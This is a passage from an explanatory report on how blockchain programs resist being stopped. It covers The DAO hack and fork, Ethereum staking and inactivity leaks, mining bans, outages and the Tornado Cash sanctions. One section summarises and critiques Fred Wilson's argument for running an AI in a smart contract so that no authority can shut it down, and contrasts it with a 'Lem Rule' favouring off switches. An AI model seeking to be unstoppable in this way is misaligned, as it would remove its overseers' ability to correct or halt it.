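| Self-destruct, until March 2024 | Delete the code and data, and send the ether elsewhere | The code in old blocks, which anyone can deploy again |
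| Self-destruct, since March 2024 | Send the ether elsewhere | The code and data |

A proxy is a small contract that users call in place of the main one. It holds the data and the money, and runs code from a second contract whose address it stores. Replacing that address changes what the service does without changing either contract's code. *Smart Contract Immutability* (Rickard, 2022) describes Ethereum's contracts as immutable in theory but mutable in execution for reasons like this. A user who wants to know whether anyone can change what a contract does has to check every other contract it relies on.

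The powers may belong to one person, to any two of three keyholders, or to a group that votes. A court has to reach enough of these people to control how the powers are used. The holders can also give up the powers permanently, for example by replacing the owner's address with one to which nobody has the key. The developers of Tornado Cash, a program that conceals the source of payments, gave up theirs in 2020.

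A change to the platform can remove an off switch from programs already running on it, as happened with Ethereum's self-destruct instruction. The instruction originally erased a contract. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP-6780* limited this to contracts that destroy themselves in the same transaction that creates them, because a planned way of storing accounts would make it impractical to find and delete all of a contract's data. For all other contracts, the instruction now only moves the ether out. The change took effect with the Dencun upgrade in March 2024 (rya-sge, 2024, *EIP-6780, selfdestruct, we won't miss you*). Some developers had used the instruction to replace a contract with a new version at the same address. In the *EIP-6780* discussion thread, one participant objected that the change could freeze money in contracts that their developers had never meant to be final. A developer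 who relied on self-destruct as a kill switch can still empty the contract, but anyone can still call its code.

A fraudster might register a bank's name in a name registry and point it at a fake website. The whitepaper's version of the registry is an immutable contract with no function for removing an entry, so its author couldn't obey a court order to delete the name. If the same code also had removal and pause functions that required the owner's key, the owner could comply within minutes. A thief who had stolen the key, or an official with a bad reason, could get a name removed just as quickly.

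An immutable contract can also fail if it stops receiving outside data it needs. Contracts can't look up facts about the world, so someone has to supply that information. The whitepaper describes a bet on the price of ether that depends on a price feed run by a named party, such as the stock exchange NASDAQ. If the exchange stopped the feed, the nodes would still run the contract, but it couldn't calculate the correct payments. The whitepaper describes this arrangement as not fully decentralised.

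### The DAO

In May 2016 investors sent more than $150 million in ether to a contract called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". It was an investment fund without managers. Investors received 100 tokens for each ether and used them to vote on which projects to finance. To get money out, they had to split off a "child DAO", a new contract with the same code, and go through several waiting periods.

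In *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, Emin Gün Sirer (2026) recalls that he and two colleagues called for a moratorium on the fund that month. One of his colleagues had warned about the type of flaw involved as early as 2014. On June 14, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that developers had identified a weakness and were said to have fixed it. Three days later, someone began to empty the fund.

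Sirer compares the flaw to a cash machine that checks a customer's balance, hands over the money and only then deducts it. A program, unlike a human customer, can make another request before the deduction. When The DAO carried out a split, it sent ether to the attacker's contract before reducing the attacker's balance. A contract runs whenever it receives a payment, and this one responded by requesting another split. The balance was still unchanged, so The DAO paid again. An attacker with 100 ether in the fund would take 2,000 by nesting twenty such requests.

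The attacker took 3,641,694 ether, which was about 5% of all the ether in existence and worth roughly $60 million at the time. The nodes had followed the code exactly, and an open letter claiming to come from the attacker, quoted by Fortune (2016), called the double payment a "feature" and the money "rightfully claimed".

Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, told users the same day that the flaw affected only The DAO and that "Ethereum itself is perfectly safe" (*CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, 2016). The stolen ether had gone into a child DAO, where a waiting period prevented the attacker from withdrawing any of it for at least 27 days. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same flaw to move about 8.1 million ether out of the attacker's reach, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*.

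Buterin proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that takes effect once most miners enforce it. Miners would reject any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or its children. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) warned that this filter would expose the network to a denial-of-service attack. Because one contract can call another, a miner might have to run a whole transaction to learn whether it involved The DAO. An attacker could send transactions that ran long computations before calling The DAO. Miners would do the work, find each transaction invalid and collect no fee. Gas normally makes such floods expensive, but the filter would have made them free, and the developers dropped it.

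### The argument over the fork

The remaining proposal was a hard fork that would take the ether back. Its supporters wanted to return the money to the investors, and feared what one thief with so much ether could do to a network worth only about $1.5 billion. They also had little time. Many people suggested an immediate fork, but a week after the theft Péter Szilágyi, a developer at the Ethereum Foundation, cautioned in *DAO Wars* (2016) that nobody fully understood the implications.

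Opponents thought the contract's code was the agreement and that the investors had accepted it. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd pointed out that The DAO was only a program running on Ethereum, yet there was heavy pressure to change Ethereum itself, some of it from Buterin. Some miners refused to join because the protocol had no defect to repair. If a majority could confiscate these coins, it could confiscate others for worse reasons.

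The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that employed many of the developers, declined to decide whether to fork, and Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that no single body could. An online poll of ether holders would determine whether the foundation's node software forked by default. More than 85% of the votes favoured the fork, according to *Ethereum Block 1,920,000*. Wilcke was right that operators could refuse the fork, but most people keep default settings, and the foundation chose to use the poll and to let it set the default.

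On July 20, 2016, at block 1,920,000, nodes running the new software carried out the fork. They moved about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs to a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) announced that about 85% of miners had switched over and that investors had already reclaimed some 4.5 million ether. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) described the fork as an "irregular state change" because it altered balances without changing the rules for running programs. The recovery contract gave a trustee special power to withdraw surplus ether, an emergency provision that The DAO had lacked.

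The remaining miners continued the old chain, on which the attacker kept the money. Its supporters named it Ethereum Classic. The Ethereum Classic Declaration of Independence held that "code is law" and called the poll unrepresentative. It accepted forks to repair or upgrade the platform but not to reverse transactions.

Everyone who owned ether before the fork now had coins on both chains. This caused trouble because a payment signed for one chain was also valid on the other, and anybody could copy it across. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) advised people to move their Classic coins to separate accounts and confirmed that the foundation would put its resources into the forked chain.

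By September, all Classic coins together were worth $119 million, and the thief held about $7 million of that, according to Fortune (2016). Classic's total value is now far below 1% of Ethereum's. Osterrieder's lecture slides (2025) list three majority attacks on Classic in 2020. Classic preserved the principle that nobody edits the record for reasons outside the code, but it had so little computing power behind it that attackers could cheaply rewrite recent blocks.

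### Overriding code by changing the platform

Nobody could return the money through The DAO's code, so people returned it by changing the platform on which the code ran. They needed most miners, exchanges and users to accept the change. Those who disagreed kept the old version running, which permanently split Ethereum in two.

Several circumstances made the fork easier than it would usually be. The network was a year old, with one dominant group of developers. A large share of its users had lost money, and the waiting period kept that money in known accounts for weeks. If the attacker had been able to sell the ether at once, the fork would have had to take it from innocent buyers.

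The fork also moved the money but left the program in place. This was enough to stop a fund, which can do nothing without money. To stop a program that harmed people without holding money, participants would have to agree on a rule that deleted its code or blocked calls to it. Anyone could then deploy the same code at a new address for the price of the gas, and participants would have to agree on another rule.

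In *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, the law professor Adam Kolber used The DAO to argue that the danger from machines depends less on how intelligent they are than on how much control they have and how hard it is to take back. The DAO was a simple program, but it controlled a fortune and had no human veto. Kolber doubted that a fork would be available next time, partly because many people oppose such interventions on principle. Ethereum has not made a similar edit since The DAO, which so far supports his doubt.

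### The program and the platform

Ethereum has no hosting firm that could drop one harmful program and keep the others running. If a program's code gives nobody the power to stop it, the authorities can try to persuade most of the network to change the rules, as it did with The DAO, or try to stop the whole network. They can also act against the people and websites around the program, which may greatly reduce its use while leaving it in place.

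Shutting down the network would stop the harmful program and every other program on it, including payments, loans and name registries whose users have done nothing wrong. Many contracts call one another, so removing even one can break others that depend on it. The more people rely on the platform for legal and useful programs, the harder it is to justify closing it because of one that is neither, and this protects anyone who deploys a harmful program.

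The venture capitalist Fred Wilson regards this protection as the main attraction of such platforms. In *Software That You Can't Shut Down*, a June 2023 post on his blog AVC, he imagined an AI that teaches children to read better than humans do, and authorities who ban it because they want humans to do the job. If the AI were in a smart contract, he wrote, it would keep running as long as people somewhere were willing to run the blockchain's nodes. He pointed out that governments have banned alcohol, sex between people who love each other, and books about racism.

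Wilson's history is sound, and the value of an off switch depends on who controls it. But his AI reading teacher would need far more computation than the gas limit allows, so in practice it would run on somebody's computers outside the contract, and the owner could switch those off. His argument would also protect a harmful AI just as much as the reading teacher. He would have to show that wrongful bans are a bigger danger than harmful programs that nobody can stop, but he considered only the bans.

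Three years earlier a lawyer had argued for the opposite policy in The Block's *All software should have an off-switch* (2020). The article draws on a comic story by Stanisław Lem about an inventor who builds a poetry-writing machine, then has to dismantle it because its verse is so moving and it draws so much electricity. From this the lawyer derived a "Lem Rule" that designers should always build an off switch, that at least one human should always be responsible for what a machine does, and that anyone who doesn't know who will be legally responsible for a machine after its release should keep it in the lab. He also rejected his law partner's argument that unstoppable software is politically neutral, because whoever decides to make it unstoppable is making a political choice.

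The rule doesn't specify who should hold the switch, and Wilson's worry applies to whoever does. Splitting the power among several keyholders in different countries, or making its use public and subject to a delay, would partly address this worry but make the switch slower to use. In the month of The DAO theft, Hacking Distributed's contributors were already discussing how to build such "escape hatches" into contracts.

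An author who keeps a key can give it up once the program has proved safe, but an author who deploys an immutable contract can't add one later. The DAO's investors learned of the flaw after they had committed their money. The author of a new program whose effects nobody knows yet therefore has reason to keep a key at first, even one who shares Wilson's distrust of governments.

### Proof of stake

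Wilson's claim depends on enough nodes staying online. Ethereum replaced miners with validators in September 2022, and the number of validators it can safely lose now depends on how much ether those validators have deposited.

A validator deposits at least 32 ether as a stake. Every twelve seconds the protocol picks a validator at random to propose a block, and over 32 of these turns, called an epoch, all validators vote on the state of the chain. When validators with two thirds of the total stake have voted for the same checkpoint, the blocks up to that point can become final. Two conflicting checkpoints would each need two thirds of the votes, so validators with at least a third of the stake would have to vote for both, and their signatures would prove it. *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, another page of Ethereum's documentation, explains that the penalty for voting for both grows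 with the number of offenders and can take their entire deposits. In Bitcoin, a payment becomes less likely to be reversed as more blocks follow it, but it never becomes final in this sense.

If validators with more than a third of the stake go offline, the rest can't reach the two-thirds majority needed to finalize new blocks. The chain still adds blocks, but skips the turns of absent validators. If 40% are missing, a block appears every 20 seconds on average. If 99% are missing, a block would at first take about 20 minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for Bitcoin after a similar loss of miners.

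After four epochs without finality, a rule called the inactivity leak begins to shrink the deposits of absent validators. eth2book's *Inactivity leak* gives the formula. In each epoch an absent validator loses a fraction t/2²⁴ of its stake, where t is the number of epochs since the chain was last final, so the losses start small and accelerate. After t epochs the share of its stake that remains is roughly

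remaining share = e^(−t²/2²⁵)

The validators still online can finalise blocks again when their stake is twice that of the absent ones. If a fraction f of the stake went offline, the absent validators' stake must fall to (1 − f)/(2f) of its original size. For f = 40% it must fall to three quarters, which takes about two weeks, and for f = 50% to one half, which takes about three. After around three weeks the protocol also begins to expel absent validators that started with 32 ether. eth2book therefore gives three weeks as a rough upper limit on the wait, however many validators are offline, although a cap on how fast validators can leave complicates the estimate.

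A government that ordered half the validators to switch off would delay finality for some weeks and cost those validators' owners half their deposits. It could achieve more by ordering validators with over two thirds of the stake to keep running but reject any block that included calls to a particular contract. Those validators could then finalise a chain without the calls.

The leak works badly if the absent validators are still running on the far side of a broken connection. Each side then counts the other's validators as absent and shrinks their stake. After a few weeks, both sides could be finalising their own chains, and restoring the connection would not merge them. The designers accepted this risk so that the chain could keep running through a catastrophe.

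The first real test came on May 11 and 12, 2023, when a software fault caused some node programs to use up their computing resources on a flood of outdated votes. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that participation fell as low as 30.7%. In that epoch validators still produced 14 of the usual 32 blocks. The second loss of finality lasted nine epochs, or nearly an hour, and triggered the leak. Finality returned without intervention, at a cost of about $0.27 per validator, according to Blockworks. Such a short failure is weak evidence of how the network would cope with three weeks without finality. Nodes can't discard old data until blocks become final, and the security firm Sigma Prime, which wrote about a failure on one of Ethereum's test networks, describes long periods without finality as "quite chaotic".

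A similar fault struck Prysm, one of the programs that validators use, in December 2025. Participation fell to about 75%, which was enough for the chain to keep finalising. Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, credited the variety of programs in use. It said that a fault in a program running more than a third of the network would have halted finality, and that a fault in one running more than two thirds could have finalised an invalid chain. Some operators had since moved to other software, and Offchain Labs said that Lighthouse, a rival program, might now run more than 56% of the network.

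## Mining bans, cable cuts and cloud outages (2021–2026)

In mid-2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, and the network lost more than half of its computing power within about two months. Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment had never been tested by a loss that large. In the years that followed, undersea cables broke, a hosting firm cut off a thousand blockchain nodes, Amazon's cloud failed, and faults crashed some of the programs that Ethereum nodes run. Some of these events slowed a chain, while others prevented many users from reaching a chain that was still running normally.

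### China's mining ban

China's share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, shortly before the ban, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, produced the figures using miners' locations from four mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and split the rewards. Those four pools had only about 37% of the network's power, so the shares are approximate.

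If they are roughly right, the Chinese government could have tried to order most of the world's miners to carry out a majority attack in 2019. It later told them to stop mining instead, which was a milder test of the network.

Rauchs (2021) reports in *Geographic shift* that the network's computing power fell by 38% in June 2021. It fell by more than half from its peak in May. *Graphing China's Cryptocurrency Crackdown* (2021) quotes Darin Feinstein, who founded two mining companies, calling this the first complete shutdown of mining in one region to affect more than 50% of the network.

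Blocks slowed down as the theory predicted. Copeland calculated in *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%* that they took 13.9 minutes on average over the roughly two weeks before the July 3 adjustment. One block on July 1 took 129 minutes, the longest wait since 2011, but this was partly due to random variation. With an average of 13.9 minutes, a wait that long should occur in about one adjustment period in six.

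The difficulty then fell by 27.9%, the largest drop in Bitcoin's history. This was the third of four successive reductions that together left the difficulty 45% below its May level, according to The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021). Because the miners left over several weeks, each adjustment offset part of the loss, and even in the worst period the time per block rose by only about 40%. The chain never stopped, and anyone with a working connection could still make payments.

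Computing power recovered in about six months. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the low point to June 27, 2021, and finds that computing power had almost returned to its earlier level by December 21 and reached a new record in February 2022. Some Chinese miners had shipped their machines abroad. The US share rose from 16.8% in April to 35.4% in August, but much of that increase reflected China's exit, since the loss of China's 46% would have raised the US share to 31% without any new machines. US computing power itself then grew by two thirds between August and January.

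Kazakhstan's share more than doubled between April and August, to 18.1%. Power cuts in late 2021 and a week-long internet shutdown in early 2022 then forced miners who had moved there to suspend work. The network as a whole still set its record that February.

The figures for China are harder to interpret. CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) pointed out that the country's reported share went from 34.3% in June to zero in July and August, then to 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden mining sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks it more likely that many miners had never stopped, but had used foreign proxy servers to make their machines appear to be in other countries, then switched to Chinese ones when they felt safer. The reported zeros were wrong, but the ban did shut down a great deal of mining, since the fall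 in worldwide computing power was real.

Mining in China continues. South China Morning Post's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* (2025) puts the country's share of global Bitcoin mining at 14% at the end of October 2025, and credits cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some provinces. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, estimates China's share at 12.2% for the third quarter of 2026, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2%. Philpot also reports that enforcement in Xinjiang is still driving miners out. At about 115 × 10^18 attempts per second, China's miners now have more computing power than the whole world had at the low point in 2021. Newer machines make more attempts with the same electricity, so the industry in China isn't necessarily as large as it was.

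On these estimates no government has a majority of the miners on its territory, though the United States and Russia together do. A falling price can also shut down miners that a ban would only displace. A Chinese miner in 2021 could ship a profitable machine to Texas, but moving a machine doesn't help if it would lose money anywhere. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and the network's computing power fell roughly 12% from its December peak. Philpot attributes the drop in computing power mainly to owners switching off older machines that no longer earned enough to cover their electricity, and also describes mining companies converting sites to AI computing.

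### Broken cables

Most internet traffic between continents runs through undersea cables, which ships' anchors and seabed movements sometimes break. In *Bitcoin Under Stress*, Wu and Neumueller (2026) measured how such breaks affected Bitcoin, using 11 years of data (2014–2025) from Bitnodes, a service that tries to contact every Bitcoin node it can find. From 385 reports of cable faults, they selected the 68 incidents that also appeared in independent data on internet outages, and compared the number of reachable nodes before and after.

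In 87% of the incidents, the number of nodes changed by less than 5%, and the median change was a 0.4% fall. In the largest incident, in March 2024, a seabed disturbance off Côte d'Ivoire damaged seven or eight cables and disrupted the internet in 13 African countries. The number of reachable nodes in the region fell by 43.6%, but the region had only five to seven nodes beforehand. The worldwide count fell by 2.5%, or about 430 nodes, nearly all of which must have been outside the region and gone offline for unrelated reasons.

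Ordinary fluctuation of this kind probably hides most of the effect of cable faults, which suggests the effect is small. However, none of these incidents came close to testing the network's limits. Even the incident off Côte d'Ivoire involved only 1–2% of the world's cables.

Wu and Neumueller simulated larger losses on a map of 225 countries, with 354 links between countries by undersea cable and 325 across land borders. The simulation removes a share of the cable links, leaves the land links in place, and finds which countries have lost their connection to the main group. It counts every node in those countries as disconnected, then checks whether the remaining nodes' internet providers can still reach one another. The threshold is the smallest share of links whose removal disconnects more than 10% of the nodes, averaged over 1,000 runs.

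| What the simulation removes | How it chooses | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea cable links | At random | 0.72–0.92, depending on the year |
| Undersea cable links | Those of the countries with the most cable links first | 0.45 |
| Undersea cable links | Those on the most shortest routes between countries first | 0.20 |
| Internet providers' routing capacity | The five networks with the most nodes | 0.05 |

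The threshold for random cuts was lowest in 2021, at 0.72, and had risen to 0.78 by 2025. It is high because most nodes are in countries with many cables and good overland connections. In the simulation, removing 98% of the cable links disconnected only about 46% of the nodes.

An attacker who chose cables well would need to cut far fewer. The most important are the 11 between Europe and North America. Wu and Neumueller describe targeted attacks as ten times more effective than random failures, but that compares a share of cables with a share of routing capacity. Measured in cables alone, the advantage is roughly fourfold. The five networks behind the 0.05 figure belong to Amazon, Google, the hosting firms Hetzner and OVH, and the American internet provider Comcast. These companies can disconnect their customers because of a court order or a change in their terms of service, whereas cutting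 a fifth of the world's cable links would take a military campaign.

If Bitcoin lost 10% of its nodes, the other 90% would keep running, and the network would split only temporarily. Wu and Neumueller chose 10% because blocks then spread noticeably more slowly, and miners in the disconnected countries risk working on blocks that the rest of the network will reject. Their simulation leaves out some ways around a broken cable, such as a satellite service that broadcasts Bitcoin's blocks.

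### Nodes behind Tor

Bitnodes can count only the nodes that accept incoming connections, about 40% of the estimated total. In 2025, 64% of those used Tor, which hides a node's internet address by passing its connections through a series of relays. The study therefore has locations for only the other 36%, or about one in seven of all Bitcoin nodes. Wu and Neumueller argue that the uncounted nodes make the network safer than their estimates imply, because many are behind home routers and so are probably more scattered than nodes in data centres.

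Few Bitcoin nodes used Tor until recently. The study counts 216 reachable nodes using it in 2019, 2,478 in 2021, 7,617 in 2022 and 13,254 in 2025. Wu and Neumueller link the increase to censorship, including an internet shutdown in Iran in 2019, the coup in Myanmar in 2021 and China's mining ban. The timing fits the events of 2021 much better than the shutdown in 2019, when only about 2% of nodes used Tor. Wu and Neumueller have no direct evidence of why node operators switched.

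Tor hides a node's internet address, which makes it hard for authorities to find the operator and serve an order. It helps large miners less, because they can't hide their electricity consumption.

It also creates a dependence on Tor's relays. When Wu and Neumueller added 9,793 relays to the simulation, the threshold for random cable cuts in 2025 rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Most of the relays' capacity is in Germany, France and the Netherlands, which have so many connections that broken cables rarely isolate them. But the result depends on how the model treats Tor. When they instead guessed where the Tor nodes themselves might be, plausible guesses gave thresholds of 0.68 to 0.78. An absurd guess, which put every Tor node in Tonga, a country with a single cable, gave 0.12.

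Wu and Neumueller say that most Bitcoin nodes would still be running even if every node outside Tor disappeared. This is more reassuring about cable cuts than about government action. Three neighbouring countries could order their hosting firms to disconnect Tor relays without identifying any Bitcoin nodes. Volunteers could set up relays elsewhere, and some node operators would go back to ordinary connections, but the simulation doesn't cover such an order.

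### When a hosting firm says no

Hetzner, a German company that rents out cheap servers, said in 2022 that running blockchain nodes breached its terms of service. In November it enforced that rule against Solana, a blockchain that also relies on validators with deposits at stake. More than 1,000 validators with 22% of the stake went offline, according to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*.

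The chain kept running, according to the crypto news site Unchained, which checked Solana's status page. People whose coins backed the affected validators stopped earning rewards, and one of Solana's founders advised them to move to validators on other hosts. Ethereum could also keep finalising blocks after losing 22% of its stake. But Hetzner had removed a fifth of Solana's stake by enforcing its own rules, with no court or government involved.

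Ethereum depends on some of the same companies. *Ethereum After the Merge*, a July 2026 Cambridge report by Neumueller, examined about 8,522 nodes. About 64% were in data centres and 36% were on home connections. Hetzner, Amazon and OVH together hosted about 40% of the total. The United States had 31% of the nodes, Germany 16%, Finland 8% and France 6%.

If the three companies also hosted 40% of the stake and all disconnected their Ethereum customers on the same day, finality would stop. It would resume once the validators had moved to other hosts or, after about two weeks, once the inactivity leak had restored it.

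It is unclear whether the companies host that much of the stake. One node can run thousands of validators or none, and Neumueller told The Block (*Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US*, 2026) that nobody knows exactly how many run behind any given node. Four Pillars' *Is Ethereum really a world computer* counts validators rather than all nodes, and attributes only 6.5% of them to Hetzner, 5.1% to OVH and more than 10% to American home internet connections. On those figures, Hetzner and OVH could both leave without stopping finality.

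By the same count, 38% of validators are in the United States. If their share of the stake is similar, an American order to switch them all off would stop finality for a time. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission claimed authority over Ethereum transactions, arguing that most of the nodes were in the United States, according to The Block.

### The Amazon outage

A program has to query an Ethereum node to find out how much ether an address holds. Few people run a node, so wallets usually send their queries and transactions to a company that runs nodes for users. MetaMask, a popular wallet, uses a company called Infura unless the user chooses another.

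On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted Infura, and some MetaMask users saw a balance of zero. CryptoSlate's *Why did MetaMask show $0 on Ethereum when AWS went offline?* explains that their money was safe on the blockchain, but the wallet could not look it up. Amazon said it had fully mitigated the fault by 6:35 a.m. New York time. *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet* (Weiss, 2025) was still reporting problems at noon at the crypto exchange Coinbase and the broker Robinhood.

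Bitcoin and Ethereum kept producing blocks throughout. Rekt's *We Have a Centralization Issue* says six "layer 2" networks, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, went offline within minutes. That looks exaggerated, since CryptoSlate describes transactions on Base, one of the six, as delayed.

Users with their own node, or with a provider that didn't depend on Amazon, could still have made payments that day. Everyone else had to wait, much as if Ethereum had stopped, except that nothing was lost and nobody had to repair the chain. A company in Infura's position could also block access deliberately, by refusing requests from one country or requests involving one smart contract. The contract would still work for anyone who reached it another way.

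### Shared software

Each Ethereum node runs two programs. An execution client processes transactions and runs smart contracts, and a consensus client follows the votes on which blocks to accept. Several teams write competing versions of each program. A fault in one version can disable the nodes running it all at once, whatever their country or hosting firm.

In January 2024 a fault in the execution client Nethermind took about 8% of Ethereum validators offline. Nethermind's developers fixed it within four hours, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. The episode drew attention to Geth, a rival client that 84% of validators used, well above the two-thirds share at which a single faulty client could finalise an invalid chain.

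Geth's share has since fallen substantially, although estimates differ. *Client diversity*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, gave Geth 41% and Nethermind 38% in October 2025. Ethernodes, a website that counts the nodes it can contact, gives lower figures for both. It counts a home computer and a server with thousands of validators as one node each, but the damage depends on a program's share of the stake.

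Counting blocks comes closer to measuring stake, because the protocol picks validators at random to propose them. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* does this for consensus clients. Data Always's *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (2025) does the same for execution clients, using blocks from the Prysm fault of December 2025. Specialist firms normally assemble about 90% of Ethereum's blocks, which hides which software the validators run. During the fault, many validators assembled their own blocks, and most of these blocks carried a label naming the software. The sample is small, at fewer than 400 blocks.

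| Program | Type | Share of nodes (Ethernodes) | Share by blocks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | Execution | 40% | 46% (Data Always) |
| Nethermind | Execution | 27% | 31% (Data Always) |
| Lighthouse | Consensus | 55% | At least 39% (Flashbots) |
| Prysm | Consensus | 21% | About 15% (Flashbots) |

The figures for Lighthouse and Prysm in the last column cover only validators that used a single consensus client, and Flashbots received no data for 14% of the turns. Geth and Lighthouse each exceed one third on both measures, so a serious fault in either could stop finality, but neither appears to exceed two thirds. Ethereum is much less exposed to faults in Geth than it was in 2024, but Lighthouse's share grew throughout 2025, partly by taking share from Prysm.

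During the Prysm fault, validators missed 248 of 1,344 turns to propose a block. Data Always found that the share of missed turns briefly exceeded 30%. Participation was back above 95% about four and a half hours after the trouble began.

The repair depended on both the developers and the node operators. Prysm's latest version already contained a setting that avoided the fault, and the developers publicly told operators to turn it on. Offchain Labs later admitted that the developers had misunderstood what the setting did, but the instruction was still correct. The developers could not change the setting on other people's machines, so operators had to do it themselves. They acted quickly because an offline validator loses money.

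## Tornado Cash: sanctions against a program nobody could delete (2022–2026)

Infura's failure in October 2025 was an accident, but in 2022 the company deliberately cut off Tornado Cash, a "mixer" that hides the link between a payment's sender and recipient. Its core was a set of immutable contracts on Ethereum. The U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned it on August 8, 2022, accusing it of repeatedly failing to keep criminals out. The Treasury said Tornado Cash had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group. The $7 billion probably includes a lot of lawful money. In a later criminal case, prosecutors alleged over $1 billion in stolen funds, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

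### How the pools worked

Ethereum's payments are public, so anyone who knows which account is a person's can follow that person's money. One user, Tyler Almeida, wanted to donate to Ukraine's war effort without Russian hackers tracing the gift to him. Judge Willett's appeals court opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) describes his situation and how Tornado Cash worked.

Tornado Cash had separate pools for deposits of exactly 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether, so that observers could not match a withdrawal to a deposit by its amount. To hide a payment of 1 ether, a user sent it to the 1-ether pool. Their computer picked a random secret and sent its hash along with the money, and the contract added the hash to a list. Days later, the user could submit a zero-knowledge proof, which showed that they knew the secret behind one of the hashes without revealing which one. The contract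 checked the proof and paid 1 ether to a new account. Each proof came with a tag unique to the deposit, so nobody could withdraw the same deposit twice.

If 1,000 people have deposited, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to the right depositor. If only one person has, the program hides nothing. Everyone who uses a pool, including thieves, relies on the other depositors for anonymity.

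The new account has no ether to pay for gas, and funding it from the old one would link the two. Third parties called relayers solved this by paying the gas and taking a fee out of the withdrawal, without ever holding the user's money.

Tornado Cash's developers included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov. At first they could update the pool contracts. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants and permanently gave up their ability to change the pools. Holders of a new token, TORN, could then vote on optional features. Some contracts, including the registry of relayers, could still be changed, but no vote could alter the pools.

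### What the sanctions removed

The sanctions prohibited Americans and anyone in the United States from dealing with Tornado Cash. Most of the service built around its contracts disappeared within days.

| Part | What happened in August 2022 |
|---|---|
| Website and email | Went offline |
| Code repository | GitHub removed it and suspended the accounts of founders and contributors |
| Access to Ethereum nodes | Infura and Alchemy, another such company, stopped serving the website |
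| Stablecoins in the pools | Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, froze at least 75,000 of them |
| Pool contracts | Kept accepting deposits and paying withdrawals |

Infura's owner said in *Infura and Alchemy are now blocking access to Tornado Cash* (The Block, 2022) that, as an American company, it had to close the accounts. Users could still reach the contracts by typing commands instead of using the website. The Linux news site LWN noted that GitHub had taken down the code and suspended the accounts of people who had worked on it.

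Circle could freeze the tokens because USDC runs on its own contract, which lets the company blacklist addresses. ForkLog's *Circle freezes USDC on Tornado Cash addresses amid U.S. sanctions* puts the amount frozen at 75,000 USDC, based on the public record. According to Blockworks' *Treasury’s Tornado Cash Sanctions Have Companies Stepping Back From Users*, this appeared to be the first freeze of a whole pool rather than one person's account. The freeze left the pool's code untouched but made the tokens inside impossible to withdraw. Ether has no issuer that could freeze it, so the ether pools kept working. Americans needed a Treasury licence to withdraw from them lawfully, though the program let them withdraw without one.

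### How far use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the effect of the sanctions by comparing weekly average deposits and withdrawals before and after them. The data covered every deposit into and withdrawal from the ether pools between January 2020 and December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
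|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

After the sanctions, total transactions on Tornado Cash fell by about 72% and stayed low. Its token, TORN, lost 60% of its value within days, compared with a 40% fall when an attacker took over the project's voting system in May 2023.

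The "before" averages go back to early 2020, when the service was new and had few users. Use was still rising in 2022, so the drop from its level just before the sanctions was probably larger than 72%. The study has no comparison group, and it can't separate users who left because they feared the law from those who couldn't find the website any more. Some large exchanges had also begun to block transactions involving the pools.

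The pools shrank much less. After a rush of withdrawals, deposits slowly built up again, and on average the three smaller pools held more ether after the sanctions than before. The 100-ether pool, which contained most of the money, held about 4,300 ether less. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the program remained viable as a privacy tool, but acknowledge that it offered less privacy. However, the comparison with early 2020 makes the pools look healthier than they were, and some of the ether may have belonged to Americans who couldn't lawfully withdraw it. Even a large pool provides less privacy when hardly anyone is using it, because an observer can use timing to narrow down which deposit a withdrawal came from.

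### Who chooses the transactions

The contracts could keep working only if someone kept including calls to them in blocks. Builders, the specialist firms that assemble most of Ethereum's blocks, usually decide which transactions to include. They choose and order transactions to increase their earnings, then sell the finished blocks to validators through a program called MEV-Boost. Builders send their blocks to a relay (unrelated to Tornado Cash's relayers), which checks them. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) explains that the relay shows the validator only a block's header and the payment offered. The relay releases the full contents once the validator has signed.

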